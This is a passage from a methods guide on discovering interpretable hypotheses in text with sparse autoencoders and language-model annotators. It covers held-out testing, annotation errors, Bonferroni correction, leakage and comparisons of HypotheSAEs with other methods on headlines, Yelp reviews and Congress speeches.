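The texts in the prompt largely determine how specific a sentence is. The texts that activate a feature most strongly often share something narrower than what the feature responds to overall. On Wikipedia articles, sampling from the top tenth of activations could give "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that responds to European leaders. Movva and colleagues therefore sampled from the top fifth for the Wikipedia articles and the headlines, and from the top half for summaries of bills in Congress. They kept the top tenth for the two large datasets, Yelp and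 the Congress speeches. Using the top-activating texts and random ones, as the software does by default, gives sentences with higher precision and lower recall, which are more likely to be too narrow.

A broad hypothesis can recover much more of the predictor's accuracy than a narrow one, as two examples from Yelp show. Reviews that mention food poisoning have ratings 2.3 stars lower than other reviews, and the difference is almost the same for reviews that criticise the service, staff or management. But the R² is 0.02 for food poisoning and 0.61 for the broader complaint, mainly because so few reviews mention food poisoning.

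A broader sentence helps only if the extra texts it covers have similar outcomes. Widening "rude waiters" to "bad service" adds reviews from other unhappy customers. The failed sentence about handling complaints was also broad, but it probably covered reviews from both happy and unhappy customers.

*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* compares broad and narrow questions more systematically. It generates yes/no questions from large clusters of texts, then from progressively smaller clusters within them, which gives 861 questions at the second level and 13,914 at the fourth. It randomly samples the narrow questions to match the number of broad ones, and tests how well the answers capture the similarity between pairs of sentences. A small model estimates the probability that each answer is yes. When the threshold for counting an answer as yes was 0.3, broad and narrow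 questions did about equally well. When it was 0.7, the broad questions did better, especially when there were few of them, because the answer to most narrow questions was then no for nearly every text.

The strict threshold is probably closer to hypothesis testing, since Movva and colleagues tell their annotator model to answer no when it is uncertain. But the experiment measured similarity between sentences, not the prediction of an outcome, and its narrow questions were chosen at random. Twenty narrow hypotheses picked by a regression for their link to the outcome should do much better than twenty random ones. The result supports favoring broad sentences when only a few are allowed, but it doesn't show how broad they should be.

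The safest approach is to write two sentences for each feature, a narrow one using strong texts from the top tenth and a broad one using strong texts from the top half, and then compare the narrow and broad sets on the validation texts. For 20 features and 1,000 texts, this takes 40,000 annotations, or about $3.50 at the guide's prices. If the two sets predict about equally well, the narrow set is usually better because readers learn more from it about what to look for.

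## Testing the hypotheses on held-out texts

Hypotheses nearly always look better on the texts that suggested them. In the econometrics example, Gemini scored abstracts from 0 to 3 for their emphasis on causal inference. Matching abstracts scored 1.95 points higher than the others in the training set but only 1.53 higher in the held-out set. With 100 held-out abstracts, part of that drop may be chance, but Modarressi and colleagues read it as slight overfitting. The test on held-out texts goes like this:

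1. Freeze the sentences, the annotator model and its prompt. Until this point, the analyst can drop, reword or add hypotheses freely, provided that nobody has looked at the held-out data.
2. Have the annotator model check every held-out text against every sentence, without seeing the outcome. For Yelp, this gives a table of zeros and ones with 10,000 rows and 20 columns.
3. Fit one regression of the outcome on all the columns together.
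4. Report the overall AUC or R², which goes into the recovered share. For each hypothesis, report the coefficient with its confidence interval, the separation score and the number of texts with the property.

A reader needs both the separation score and the coefficient, because only the coefficient accounts for the other hypotheses. In the Congress speeches, passages that discuss economic growth are only 1 percentage point more likely to be Republican than other passages, yet the hypothesis is significant in the joint regression of Movva and colleagues. This could happen if speakers who discuss growth often also criticise government policy, which is more common among Democrats, since the regression separates the two properties. Conversely, when two hypotheses are paraphrases of each other, the regression divides their shared effect between them, so neither may be significant even if each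 separates the texts well.

### Where to fit the weights

For their main results, Movva and colleagues fit the joint regression to the held-out annotations and measure its accuracy on the same annotations. This overstates the hypotheses' accuracy, because the regression can fit chance patterns in the held-out set. Twenty columns of coin flips would reach an R² of about 20/n on the n texts used for fitting. For 10,000 reviews that is 0.002, which is negligible, but for 589 survey answers it is 0.034, almost as much as the gain of 0.039 from the named concepts in the inflation example.

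A model fitted and scored on the same 4,400 headline pairs would get an AUC of about 0.54 from twenty columns of coin flips, instead of 0.5. This inflation is much smaller when the hypotheses contain real signal, roughly 0.003 for an AUC of 0.69.

There are two ways to avoid the problem. Modarressi and colleagues fit the weights on training texts and apply them unchanged to the held-out texts, which requires annotating the training texts as well. The other is to split the held-out set into five parts and predict each part with weights fitted on the other four. This needs no extra annotations, and because the hypotheses are already fixed, no text affects its own prediction.

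The coefficients and their p-values should come from a regression on the held-out texts. The analyst chose the hypotheses because they fit the training outcomes, so a useless hypothesis could easily look significant on the training texts.

### What annotator mistakes do

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reviews complain about rude staff. The annotator model finds 90 of these and also answers yes for 45 of the other 900, regardless of their ratings. Although it is right about 94.5% of the reviews, a third of its yes answers are wrong. As a result, the separation score falls to 66% of its true value, and the variation in stars that the hypothesis explains on its own falls to 56% of its true value. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the general point that annotation errors can bias later estimates even when accuracy and agreement between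 annotators are high.

In a joint regression, random annotation errors can also cause part of one hypothesis's effect to be attributed to another. If rude staff and slow service often occur together, and "complains about rude staff" is annotated badly, the coefficient on a well-annotated "complains about slow service" will be too large because it includes some of the effect of rude staff.

Unlike random noise in the outcome, random annotation mistakes lower the recovered share, because the benchmark predictor doesn't use the annotations and loses nothing.

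Systematic annotation mistakes can bias the results in either direction. Modarressi and colleagues give the example of a model that answers yes to "talks about cars" for any text with a vehicle in it, including boats. The two groups of texts may really differ, but the difference could be in how often they mention boats. An annotator model that answers yes to "complains about rude staff" for every angry review is measuring anger. Anger probably predicts stars better than rudeness does, so the mistake would raise both the coefficient and the recovered share. The share would still correctly describe how well the annotations predict, but it wouldn't show that rude staff explain the ratings.

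The econometrics abstracts may contain a case of this. One of Gemini's five themes was a focus on microeconomics, and Gemini scored the matching abstracts higher on it in both the training set (0.80 against 0.16) and the held-out set (0.55 against 0.38). A member of the research team scored the same held-out abstracts and found the opposite (0.55 against 0.89). The difference in the human scores is only about 1.7 standard errors from zero, so the true direction is uncertain, but an analyst with only Gemini's scores would have seen no sign of a problem.

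In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a Type S error occurs when human and machine annotations both give a significant result but with opposite signs, and a Type M error occurs when the signs agree but the sizes differ. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that different language models make different mistakes, so both the size and the direction of the bias can change with the model. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, found that switching the model or the prompt in applications to finance and politics changed the size, significance and even the sign of regression coefficients. Annotating a few hundred texts with a second model is an inexpensive check, but it can miss mistakes that both models make.

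### What a sample of human labels can correct

People don't have to annotate the whole held-out set. Modarressi and colleagues describe an estimator that combines machine annotations of every text with human annotations of a random subset:

corrected gap = machine gap on all texts − (machine gap − human gap, both on the subset)

Suppose the annotator model finds a property in 12% of Republican passages and 5% of Democratic ones, a gap of 7 points. People then label 300 random passages from each party. On these passages, the model's rate is 4 points above the human rate for Republicans and 1 point above it for Democrats, so the model exaggerates the gap by 3 points and the corrected gap is 4. As long as the labeled passages are random and the human labels are treated as the truth, this estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, though a worse model makes it less precise.

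The general approach, called prediction-powered inference, also works for regression coefficients. Ludwig and colleagues show that adding machine annotations can give more precise estimates than human labels alone. Modarressi and colleagues found diminishing returns to human labelling on their abstracts, so labelling everything by hand may not be worthwhile. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) adds that keeping the model's probability for each possible answer, instead of only its most likely answer, can affect how precise the human-assisted estimate is.

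For rare properties, the human sample should include extra texts that the model marked yes, which are then given less weight in the analysis. It also needs some texts marked no, because any cases the model missed will be among them.

These corrections change the estimates for each hypothesis but not the annotations of the other texts, so the overall accuracy of the regression stays the same. To find what share the hypotheses would recover with human annotation, the analyst has to calculate all three accuracies on the human-labelled texts. With a few hundred texts, the interval around that share will usually be wide.

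### Reducing a graded property to yes or no

Even a perfect annotator loses information when giving yes/no answers about a property that comes in degrees. Suppose the strength of complaints follows a bell curve across reviews and ratings fall linearly as complaints get stronger. A yes/no annotation that splits the reviews at the median explains 64% as much of the variation in ratings as the full scale would. If only the strongest 10% of complaints count as a yes, this falls to 34%.

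The loss is often smaller for a whole set of hypotheses, because several sentences can cover different parts of one scale. "Mentions mediocre food" and "mentions food poisoning" together show more about how bad a meal was than either does alone. On Yelp, R² falls by 0.06 when annotations replace the activations of the 20 selected features. Movva and colleagues list yes/no answers, imperfect sentences and unfaithful annotation as possible causes, but their experiment can't separate them.

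An analyst can partly separate the effect of the yes/no format from the effects of wording and annotation quality by also asking for graded answers. Modarressi and colleagues used scores from 0 to 3. Running the regression on validation texts with each kind of answer shows how much accuracy is lost by using yes/no answers. If the graded scores predict much better, it makes sense to keep them, though a reader then has to know what separates a 1 from a 2. If they don't, the next things to check are the wording of the hypotheses and the quality of the annotations.

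### Correcting for many tests

If 20 hypotheses are all useless and the analyst tests each at the usual 5% level, one will pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests:

0.05 / 20 = 0.0025

With this threshold, which Movva and colleagues use, the chance of any false positive is at most 5%, whether or not the hypotheses overlap.

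Real but modest effects can fail a stricter significance threshold. For example, with 4,400 texts, an evenly split yes/no outcome, and a property that appears in 5% of the texts, the separation score has a standard error of 0.035. An estimate has to reach 0.07 to pass at the 5% level and 0.105 to pass at 0.0025. A hypothesis that fails may therefore be true, and it can still add to the overall accuracy, so the recovered share should include it.

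The correction has to count every hypothesis tested on the held-out set. An analyst who tests 100 hypotheses and reports only the best 20 still needs a threshold of 0.0005. Hypotheses rejected on training or validation texts don't count, which is a good reason to do most of the screening there.

In the project that Dell and Rambachan cite, a strict correction left only 13 of 3,296 candidates. For *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 675 problems, each about how two collections of text differ. They set aside half of each collection for validation. They used GPT-3 to propose hypotheses from the other half and a smaller language model to reject those with a p-value above 0.001. To validate a hypothesis, the researchers had three crowd workers rate how certain they were that it was true of each sampled text.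 They then averaged the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the two collections.

If all 3,296 hypotheses were useless, about 165 would still pass at the 5% level by chance. A Bonferroni correction for that many tests lowers the threshold to 0.000015. Thirteen hypotheses passed, but more are probably true. Human ratings were too expensive to collect for the whole validation half, so the researchers used samples, and many true differences were probably too small to pass such a strict test.

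### Why the best hypothesis looks better than it is

A correction for multiple tests controls false positives but doesn't correct inflated effect estimates. Suppose all 20 hypotheses have a true separation of 0.10 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.035. The highest of 20 independent estimates will be about 0.165 on average. An analyst who reports only that hypothesis will overstate its separation by about two-thirds, even if the held-out set was never used before the test.

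The same thing happens to every hypothesis that just passes the threshold. In this example, an estimate has to exceed 0.105 to be significant at the 0.0025 level, and the estimates that do average about 0.13. A follow-up experiment planned around the published figure would probably be too small.

Dell and Rambachan recommend statistical corrections for estimates chosen because they were high. A simpler solution is to keep a second held-out set and use it to estimate the chosen hypothesis again. Reporting all 20 estimates also helps, because readers can see how far the highest one exceeds the others.

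Calculating the recovered share from all the frozen hypotheses avoids this problem, unless the analyst runs several methods and publishes only the best result. Dropping the insignificant hypotheses and recalculating the accuracy on the same texts also causes it.

### Leakage

Leakage means that information about the held-out outcomes reaches a model before the test. Splitting the Upworthy data by experiment doesn't fully prevent it, because some headlines were reused across experiments. Movva and colleagues kept identical headlines in the same split and urge other researchers to do the same. If a reused headline won in training, it will probably win again, so a hypothesis that only fits accidents in the training set may seem to hold on new data. The benchmark predictor probably gains even more from leakage than the hypotheses do, because a headline can nearly be identified from 1,536 numbers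 but usually not from 20 yes/no answers. This kind of leakage could therefore lower the recovered share while raising both accuracies.

Chunks of one speech cause the same problem, so Movva and colleagues kept them in the same split. But they don't describe separating speakers, so the embedding predictor may learn that a particular senator often talks about a particular dam. That is fine for predicting party from other speeches by the same members. To test predictions for new members, the analyst should keep all of each speaker's speeches in one split.

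The language model is harder to check, because it may have seen the held-out texts and their outcomes in pretraining. Ludwig and colleagues treat hypothesis generation as a kind of prediction, and argue that the results are valid only if the model's training data don't overlap with the researcher's sample. They found that GPT-4o appears to have memorised the exact text of many financial headlines and Congressional bills. A model can memorise a text without knowing its outcome, but some outcomes, such as the party of a speaker in Congress, are easy to find online.

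HypotheSAEs limits the effect of such knowledge, because the interpreter model only describes what activates a feature and the annotator model only answers yes or no. An annotator model that recognises a speech by a famous Democrat might still be too likely to answer yes when asked whether it "criticizes Republican leadership". Prompting a language model to predict the outcome directly is riskier, because if the model recalls some answers, the benchmark will be too high and the recovered share too low.

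Ludwig and colleagues recommend open models with documented training data or a clear cut-off date. The analyst can then test on texts published after that date. If only a closed model is suitable, comparing its accuracy on texts from before and after its stated cut-off gives some idea of how much its accuracy depends on having seen the texts in training, though the texts may also have changed over time.

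### Splitting the sample or testing every concept

Modarressi and colleagues test whether the text predicts the outcome at all before asking which themes matter. They keep the benchmark's predictions fixed, shuffle the held-out labels 10,000 times, and recalculate the benchmark's lead over the trivial rule each time. None of the shuffles matched Gemini's actual lead of 15 abstracts. The test works for any predictor and any sample size, provided the predictor never had access to the held-out labels. It makes sense to run it first, because a recovered share is meaningless if the benchmark has no real lead.

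Passing the test shows only that some signal exists. A topic model on the same abstracts passed with a p-value of 0.041, although it was only two percentage points more accurate than the trivial rule and its recovered share was 13%.

Modarressi and colleagues also propose that a third party keep the held-out data until the analyst has committed to a list of themes, so that the analyst can't look at the data early. They prefer this to registering the whole analysis in advance, because a language model can give different output on the same data and a person has to see the themes to judge whether they are meaningful.

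Keeping some texts for testing leaves fewer for finding hypotheses. With a few hundred survey answers, both halves may be too small. Jacob Carlson's *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* avoids this split by testing every concept in a fixed list. A pretrained SAE turns each text into about 10,000 yes/no indicators, one per feature, and the analyst tests each indicator for a link with the variable of interest. The list doesn't depend on the outcomes, so the analyst can use all the texts in these tests. A language model describes only the features that pass, and the descriptions are then evaluated on a separate set of texts.

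With 10,000 tests, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.000005, which few effects in a small survey could meet. Carlson instead controls the probability of making k or more false discoveries, where the analyst chooses k. If k is 5 and the method yields 40 discoveries, the analyst can be 95% confident that at least 36 are real. The threshold also accounts for how the indicators vary together, so 50 features that all respond to fuel prices don't count as 50 unrelated tests. Carlson proves that the guarantee holds approximately in large samples, even with many more concepts than texts.

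The guarantee covers the SAE features, not the sentences that describe them. If a feature responds to complaints about fuel prices and the language model calls it "mentions driving", the description is wrong even though the discovery is real. Measuring the recovered share also requires held-out texts. Using the same 500 answers to select 20 concepts out of 10,000 and to measure how well those 20 predict will overstate their accuracy, for the same reason that the best of 20 hypotheses looks better than it is.

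## Results on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with BERTopic, NLParam and HypoGeniC on the headlines, Yelp reviews and Congress speeches. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. GPT-4o-mini annotated the held-out texts for every list, and a joint regression measured how well each list predicted the outcome. In the last column, a hypothesis counts as significant if its coefficient's p-value is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, and the brackets give the counts for headlines, Yelp and Congress in that order.

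| Method | Headlines, AUC | Yelp, R² | Congress, AUC | Significant out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.693 | 0.755 | 0.702 | 45 (15, 15, 15) |
| BERTopic | 0.619 | 0.647 | 0.636 | 23 (1, 12, 10) |
| NLParam | 0.660 | 0.583 | 0.650 | 24 (5, 11, 8) |
| HypoGeniC | 0.646 | 0.775 | 0.675 | 20 (3, 12, 5) |

HypotheSAEs predicts best on headlines and speeches. HypoGeniC does slightly better on Yelp, though partly with hypotheses that nearly restate the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience".

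The gaps in AUC are larger than they look, because guessing scores 0.5. All four methods are compared with the same embedding predictor, so the ratio of two methods' recovered shares equals the ratio of their gains over chance. On headlines, BERTopic gains 0.119 and HypotheSAEs gains 0.193, so BERTopic recovers 62% as much as HypotheSAEs. HypoGeniC recovers 76% as much as HypotheSAEs on headlines, 87% on speeches and 103% on reviews.

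With 4,400 headline pairs, an AUC near 0.69 has a standard error of about 0.008. The gap of 0.014 between NLParam and HypoGeniC on headlines could easily be due to chance, but HypotheSAEs' lead of 0.033 over NLParam probably isn't. The standard error doesn't include variation between runs, and each method produced only one list of hypotheses per dataset.

A single hypothesis accounts for much more of the accuracy on some datasets than on others. On Yelp, the HypotheSAEs hypothesis about dissatisfaction with service, staff or management alone has an R² of 0.61, four-fifths of what all 20 hypotheses achieve together. On Congress, "criticizes government policies or actions" alone reaches an AUC of 0.63, which provides nearly two-thirds of the full list's gain over chance. On headlines, no single hypothesis exceeds an AUC of 0.58, which provides about two-fifths of the full list's gain. A short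 list can therefore do well on Yelp if it includes one good hypothesis about general dissatisfaction, while accuracy on headlines has to come from many weak hypotheses.

### Differences in data, models and tuning

HypotheSAEs and BERTopic used every training text, but Movva and colleagues gave NLParam and HypoGeniC at most 20,000 to keep each method within 50 times the cost and running time of HypotheSAEs. They estimate that running either one on all 200,000 Yelp reviews would have cost over $500 and taken 78 hours. The 20,000-text limit can't explain the results on headlines, where both methods could use the whole training set. It may have lowered their accuracy on the other two datasets, although HypoGeniC came first on Yelp with a tenth of the reviews.

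HypoGeniC also used a weaker model to write hypotheses, which may explain some of HypotheSAEs' lead over it. HypoGeniC's software uses one language model for everything, and Movva and colleagues kept the default, GPT-4o-mini, while HypotheSAEs used GPT-4o to write its hypotheses. The amount of tuning also varied. The team used validation texts to choose the SAE sizes and BERTopic's minimum cluster size, trying six values from 10 to 500 for the latter, but ran NLParam and HypoGeniC mostly on default settings. The team also developed HypotheSAEs, so they knew best how to get good results from it.

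The ranking may still be right, but these points weaken the case for attributing a gap like 0.702 against 0.675 to the methods themselves. The difference in running cost, however, is far too large for tuning to explain.

### The significant hypotheses

HypotheSAEs found that headlines tend to get more clicks when they mention being surprised, shocked or unprepared (a separation score of 0.16) or describe situations that evoke discomfort or embarrassment (0.16). They tend to get fewer clicks when they ask the reader a question (−0.12), mention environmental issues (−0.15) or describe actions that benefit a community (−0.16).

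The result on questions is the best supported, because three different methods found it. NLParam's version is "poses a rhetorical question", with a separation of −0.12, and HypoGeniC's is "poses a rhetorical question that may disengage the reader", with −0.11. The three results aren't independent tests, because they all use the same headlines and the same annotator model. HypoGeniC's wording is worse than the others, because the annotator has to guess the question's effect as well as spot the question.

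BERTopic produced only one significant headline hypothesis. It groups texts by subject, which does little to distinguish the two headlines in a pair, since they are for the same article and will often share a subject. It did much better on Congress, where ten of its hypotheses were significant.

For the Congress speeches, NLParam's hypotheses include "includes numerical data" and "employs emotional or dramatic language", which would fit speeches on almost any subject. HypotheSAEs' list includes a more specific hypothesis, "criticizes tax breaks or advantages for the wealthy". Passages that do this are 44 percentage points less likely to come from Republicans than passages that don't.

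Some of the hypotheses that predict a speaker's party in Congress have little to do with political beliefs. The one most strongly associated with Republicans is use of the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", and two others concern committee hearings and the scheduling of Senate votes. Republicans held the majority in both chambers at the time, and the majority party manages floor proceedings. Under a Democratic majority, these associations would probably weaken or reverse.

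The number of significant hypotheses only roughly measures how many distinct findings a method produced, because with 10,000 reviews even close paraphrases can both be significant. Six of HypotheSAEs' 15 significant Yelp hypotheses are about staff or service, so its total of 45 significant hypotheses represents fewer than 45 distinct findings.

Movva and colleagues also asked three researchers in computational science to rate the significant hypotheses on headlines and Congress. By majority vote, they rated 24 of HypotheSAEs' 30 hypotheses helpful, 29 interpretable, and 23 both. BERTopic came second, with 7 rated both. But BERTopic had only 11 significant hypotheses on these datasets, so its success rate was 64%, compared with 77% for HypotheSAEs. Most of the gap between 23 and 7 comes from HypotheSAEs having more significant hypotheses. The raters didn't see the Yelp hypotheses, so the ratings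 can't show whether HypoGeniC's higher score there came from less useful statements.

### The same pipeline without an SAE

HypotheSAEs differs from the other methods in several ways, so the scores above don't show how much the SAE contributes. To test this, Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE's features and kept the later steps. In one version, they selected 20 entries directly from the embedding. In another, they first compressed the embedding to 256 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the texts vary most. In the last, they trained a small network to predict the outcome through 20 hidden units and then named the units.

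| Source of features | Significant out of 60 | Mean accuracy on the three datasets | Mean F1 of the sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 45 | 0.717 | 0.84 |
| Embedding entries | 30 | 0.706 | 0.55 |
| PCA | 23 | 0.697 | 0.55 |
| 20 hidden units | 27 | 0.699 | 0.64 |

The mean accuracy averages two AUCs and an R², so it is only useful for comparing the rows. Guessing would score 0.33. By this measure, hypotheses written from raw embedding entries achieve about 97% of the SAE version's gain over chance, so the SAE hardly raises the recovered share. Its benefit is a larger number of distinct hypotheses that describe their features more accurately. Movva and colleagues also say that the other versions tend to produce generic sentences.

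The sentences predict surprisingly well for an F1 of 0.55, since a statement true of every text would score 0.67. This is probably because the final regression uses only the annotations. When a language model reads texts from the two ends of a predictive but mixed dimension, it may write something general, such as "expresses dissatisfaction", that describes the dimension poorly but predicts star ratings well. Hypotheses can therefore recover a large share of the accuracy while explaining little about the features behind them.

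The version with 20 hidden units starts from a network similar to NLParam's, but its mean accuracy is well above NLParam's (0.699 versus 0.631). The two differ in how they name the units and in how many training texts they use, so one of those differences probably accounts for much of the gap.

### Accuracy lost at each step

To see where HypotheSAEs loses accuracy, Movva and colleagues fitted a separate regression on each of four successive representations of the texts: the embeddings, the activations of all SAE features, the activations of the 20 selected features, and the annotations of the 20 written hypotheses. The regression on embeddings is the benchmark predictor, so the total drop in accuracy from the first regression to the last is the accuracy that the hypotheses do not recover.

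| Step | Dataset that loses most here | Loss | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings to all SAE features | Headlines | 0.08 AUC | More texts or a different SAE |
| All SAE features to the selected 20 | Congress | The dataset's only loss | More hypotheses |
| Selected features to written hypotheses | Yelp | 0.06 R² | Better sentences or annotations |

Calculating the recovered share requires the embedding regression's score as well as the losses. Movva and colleagues have published the data and a notebook for reproducing their experiments, so an analyst can fit that regression and calculate the shares.

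**Headlines.** Movva and colleagues found that training a larger SAE, which might have reduced the loss at that step, didn't raise the AUC. They suspect that about 14,000 headlines are too few to make use of more features. An easy way to check this would be to train the SAE on more headlines, since training it doesn't require outcomes. The team had downloaded 122,565 headlines but used only the best and worst from each test. The unused ones are mostly variants on the same articles, though, so they would help less than the same number of unrelated headlines.

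There are other possible causes. The two headline SAEs compress the embedding's 1,536 numbers into 288 features between them, with at most 12 active on any headline. They may also have dropped details of phrasing that affect clicks. Compressing the embeddings to 288 numbers with PCA and fitting the same regression would help separate the effect of compression from that of sparsity. If the AUC fell by a similar amount, compression would be the more likely cause, and if it fell much less, sparsity would be.

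For the congressional speeches, all 4,096 SAE features together predict party as well as the embeddings do. The regression loses that accuracy only when it is limited to 20 features. The optimistic interpretation is that the speeches contain many more than 20 useful patterns. When Movva and colleagues asked for 100 hypotheses instead, 33 were significant.

The 20 selected features might also be too narrow to cover enough speeches. That is less likely here, because the team chose the SAE's size by how well its best 20 features predicted party on the validation texts. The L1 regression may still have picked a poor set, which an analyst can check by comparing it with sets from other selection methods.

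AUC did not fall in the last step, which Movva and colleagues take as a sign that the sentences describe the features very well. But the annotator model reads the speeches themselves, so it can also gain accuracy, and an unchanged AUC shows that any gains and losses roughly balance. For example, if a feature responds to only half of the passages that criticise Republican leaders and the annotator finds all of them, the gain could hide a loss from poor wording elsewhere.

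On Yelp, adding the loss of 0.06 back to the final score gives an R² of about 0.82 for the activations of the 20 selected features. The written hypotheses keep about 93% of that. In the inflation survey, the corresponding step kept only 66% of the gain, so the accuracy lost by naming features varies between datasets.

The loss could come from wording, annotation errors or the yes/no format. Choosing the best of ten candidate sentences per feature gave an R² of 0.76, the same as choosing the best of three in the main experiment, which is some evidence against wording as the cause. Generating more candidates with GPT-4o therefore doesn't seem to recover the missing accuracy. A better interpreter model might, but graded answers or a better annotator model look more promising to try first.

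### What the hypotheses add to earlier findings

A hypothesis can predict well even if it repeats what researchers already know. To check for such repetition, Movva and colleagues put their hypotheses and earlier findings into the same regression.

On headlines, the five hypotheses from Batista and Ross reached an AUC of 0.59. Adding HypotheSAEs' 15 significant hypotheses raised it to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant. The reverse comparison is more informative, because 15 hypotheses have an advantage over five. HypotheSAEs' own list of 20 scores 0.693, so the five earlier hypotheses add less than 0.01 to it.

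Robertson and colleagues (2023) had studied the same headlines using dictionaries, which are lists of words sorted by tone, and found that negative words increase clicks and positive words reduce them. HypotheSAEs found effects in the same direction but linked them to particular kinds of content, such as offensive behaviour on the negative side and community initiatives on the positive side. An editor can act on these findings more easily than on a general preference for negative words, but they don't prove that these kinds of content explain the dictionary result.

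For the congressional speeches, the baseline was the 300 two- and three-word phrases from the earlier study of party language. Adding the 33 significant hypotheses from the run of 100 raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 stayed significant after controlling for the phrases. The phrases were at a disadvantage because a passage of at most ten sentences will contain few of them, whereas an annotator can recognise criticism of oil companies in any wording.

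Both figures could be somewhat too high. If the team fitted the weights on the 12,000 held-out passages, as in its main results, 300 columns of random numbers could reach an AUC of up to about 0.59 by overfitting. This would inflate the score of the phrases alone more than the combined score, because overfitting matters less when there is more real signal, so the true contribution of the hypotheses would be larger than the reported 0.13. Choosing the 33 for their significance on the same passages inflates the reported contribution, but probably only slightly with this many texts.

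### Tests with known answers

No one knows all the reasons people click on a headline, so the real datasets can't show which reasons a method has missed. Movva and colleagues therefore built outcomes from known categories. In one test, they took 11,979 Wikipedia articles in 69 categories and labelled those in the five most common categories positive. They repeated the test with the 15 most common Wikipedia categories, and with the five most common categories among about 21,000 bills from the US Congress. Each method received only the texts and the yes/no labels, and had to produce as many hypotheses as there were positive categories.

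The evaluation pairs each hypothesis with the category whose labels best match its annotations, using every category once. The F1 score in the table measures how well the annotations agree with those labels.

| Method | Wikipedia, 5: F1 | AUC | Wikipedia, 15: F1 | AUC | Bills, 5: F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
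| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

HypotheSAEs has the highest score in every column. GPT-4o also judged how similar in meaning each hypothesis was to its category. On that measure, BERTopic scored higher than HypotheSAEs on the bills, 0.88 to 0.78.

The categories determine the outcome in these tests, so the correct list with perfect annotations would have an AUC of 1. HypotheSAEs recovers 68% of the possible gain on both Wikipedia tests and 78% on the bills. This share can't be calculated for clicks or star ratings, because their maximum AUC is unknown.

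The individual matches show that a hypothesis can name the right subject, and strike a reader as a good description, but still lose accuracy because it is too broad or too narrow. "Is about episodes of The Simpsons television show" has an F1 of 0.92. "Is about hurricanes or tropical storms" has only 0.52, because it also covers Pacific storms and the category contains only Atlantic ones. "Is about a historical battle" has 0.36, because the category includes only battles from 1800 onwards. "Is about a New York State Route" has 0.71, because it is too narrow for a category that covers roads across the north-eastern United States.

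HypotheSAEs had some help in matching those boundaries. When sampling texts for the interpreter model, Movva and colleagues chose a range of activations that made the Wikipedia hypotheses about as specific as the categories. An analyst studying a real outcome has no known categories to adjust to. The tests also favour methods that look for subjects, because every correct answer is a subject, and their labels contain no random noise. They therefore give little evidence of how well a method finds patterns in style or patterns with weak effects. NLParam, for example, scored poorly here, which fits with its trouble dividing a single prediction into separate parts, but it came second on headlines.

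### Evidence from other groups

All the scores above come from the team that developed HypotheSAEs. Other researchers have applied the method to different texts, as Dell and Rambachan did with the inflation survey, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* builds on it. This work makes it less likely that HypotheSAEs is useful only when its developers apply it, but it can't confirm the scores on headlines, reviews and speeches because it didn't repeat the original comparison.

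Anyone who repeats the original comparison should run each method several times, give HypoGeniC the same hypothesis-writing model as the other methods, and switch the software back to the original language models. The newer defaults would test a different version of the pipeline, so a different score wouldn't show that the original score was wrong.

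## Shares recovered in case notes, photographs, surveys and preference data

Researchers have also measured recovered shares for social workers' notes, mug shots and people's choices between chatbot answers. The published figures range from 27% to 93%, but much of that spread arises because the studies used different numerators and denominators.

### Five themes in child-protection notes

In Michigan, investigators of suspected child maltreatment visit the home, interview the family, contact teachers and doctors, and then decide whether to open a case. Dell and Rambachan describe a study by Baron and colleagues (2026) of these decisions, which found that 36% of investigators outperformed a machine-learning algorithm trained on structured administrative data. Those investigators' use of the structured data didn't explain their advantage, so Baron and colleagues looked for an explanation in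 the case notes.

They first built a predictor on embeddings of the notes to estimate whether the investigator would open a case. Within each bin of equal structured risk, they then gave a language model the notes with the highest and lowest scores. The model named five themes:

- corroborated harm or injury
- absent, ambiguous or contradictory evidence of abuse
- evidence that the child is adequately cared for
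- an absent caregiver, an unstable placement or abandonment
- a caregiver who involves the child in dangerous or exploitative conduct

The five themes recover about 84% of the embedding predictor's AUC gain over chance on held-out notes. If the predictor's AUC were 0.80, for example, the themes would reach about 0.75. Dell and Rambachan report neither the AUCs nor an uncertainty interval, so the precision of the 84% figure is unknown.

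An 84% share from five hypotheses is impressive, but this may be a fairly easy task. The same investigator writes the notes and makes the decision, so they may write the notes partly to justify the decision, much as Yelp reviewers justify their star ratings. The themes are also close to the reasons anyone would expect for opening or not opening a case.

The 84% share is measured above chance, so it includes any accuracy the themes get from information that is also in the structured data. Binning by structured risk affects which notes the language model compares, but it doesn't remove this overlap from the share. The share could be lower or higher if it were measured above a baseline that uses the structured data.

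The themes also helped with the original question about investigators. Better investigators were 10.1 percentage points more likely to record evidence of adequate care and 7.3 points more likely to record ambiguous or contradictory evidence of abuse. Dell and Rambachan connect this with confirmation bias. A classic remedy for that bias is to look for evidence against one's first impression. But the notes contain only what investigators wrote down, so better investigators may search harder for evidence in a family's favour, or they may find as much as their colleagues and record more of it. Dell and Rambachan suggest asking whether training other investigators to search for such evidence would improve their decisions, which an experiment could test.

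This result doesn't depend on the 84%, because a theme could distinguish good investigators from the rest while barely improving predictions of case openings.

### Two features of mug shots

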